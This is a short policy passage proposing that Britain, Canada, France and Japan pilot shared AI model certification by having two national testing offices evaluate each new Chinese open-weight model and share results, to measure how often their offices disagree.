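The Paris signatories could try some shared certification without waiting for Washington. Britain, Canada, France and Japan all belong to the testing network. Two of their testing offices could examine each new Chinese open-weight model, run some of their tests separately and share the full results with the others. This would show the four countries how often their offices disagree before they rely on one another's tests of a closed American model.
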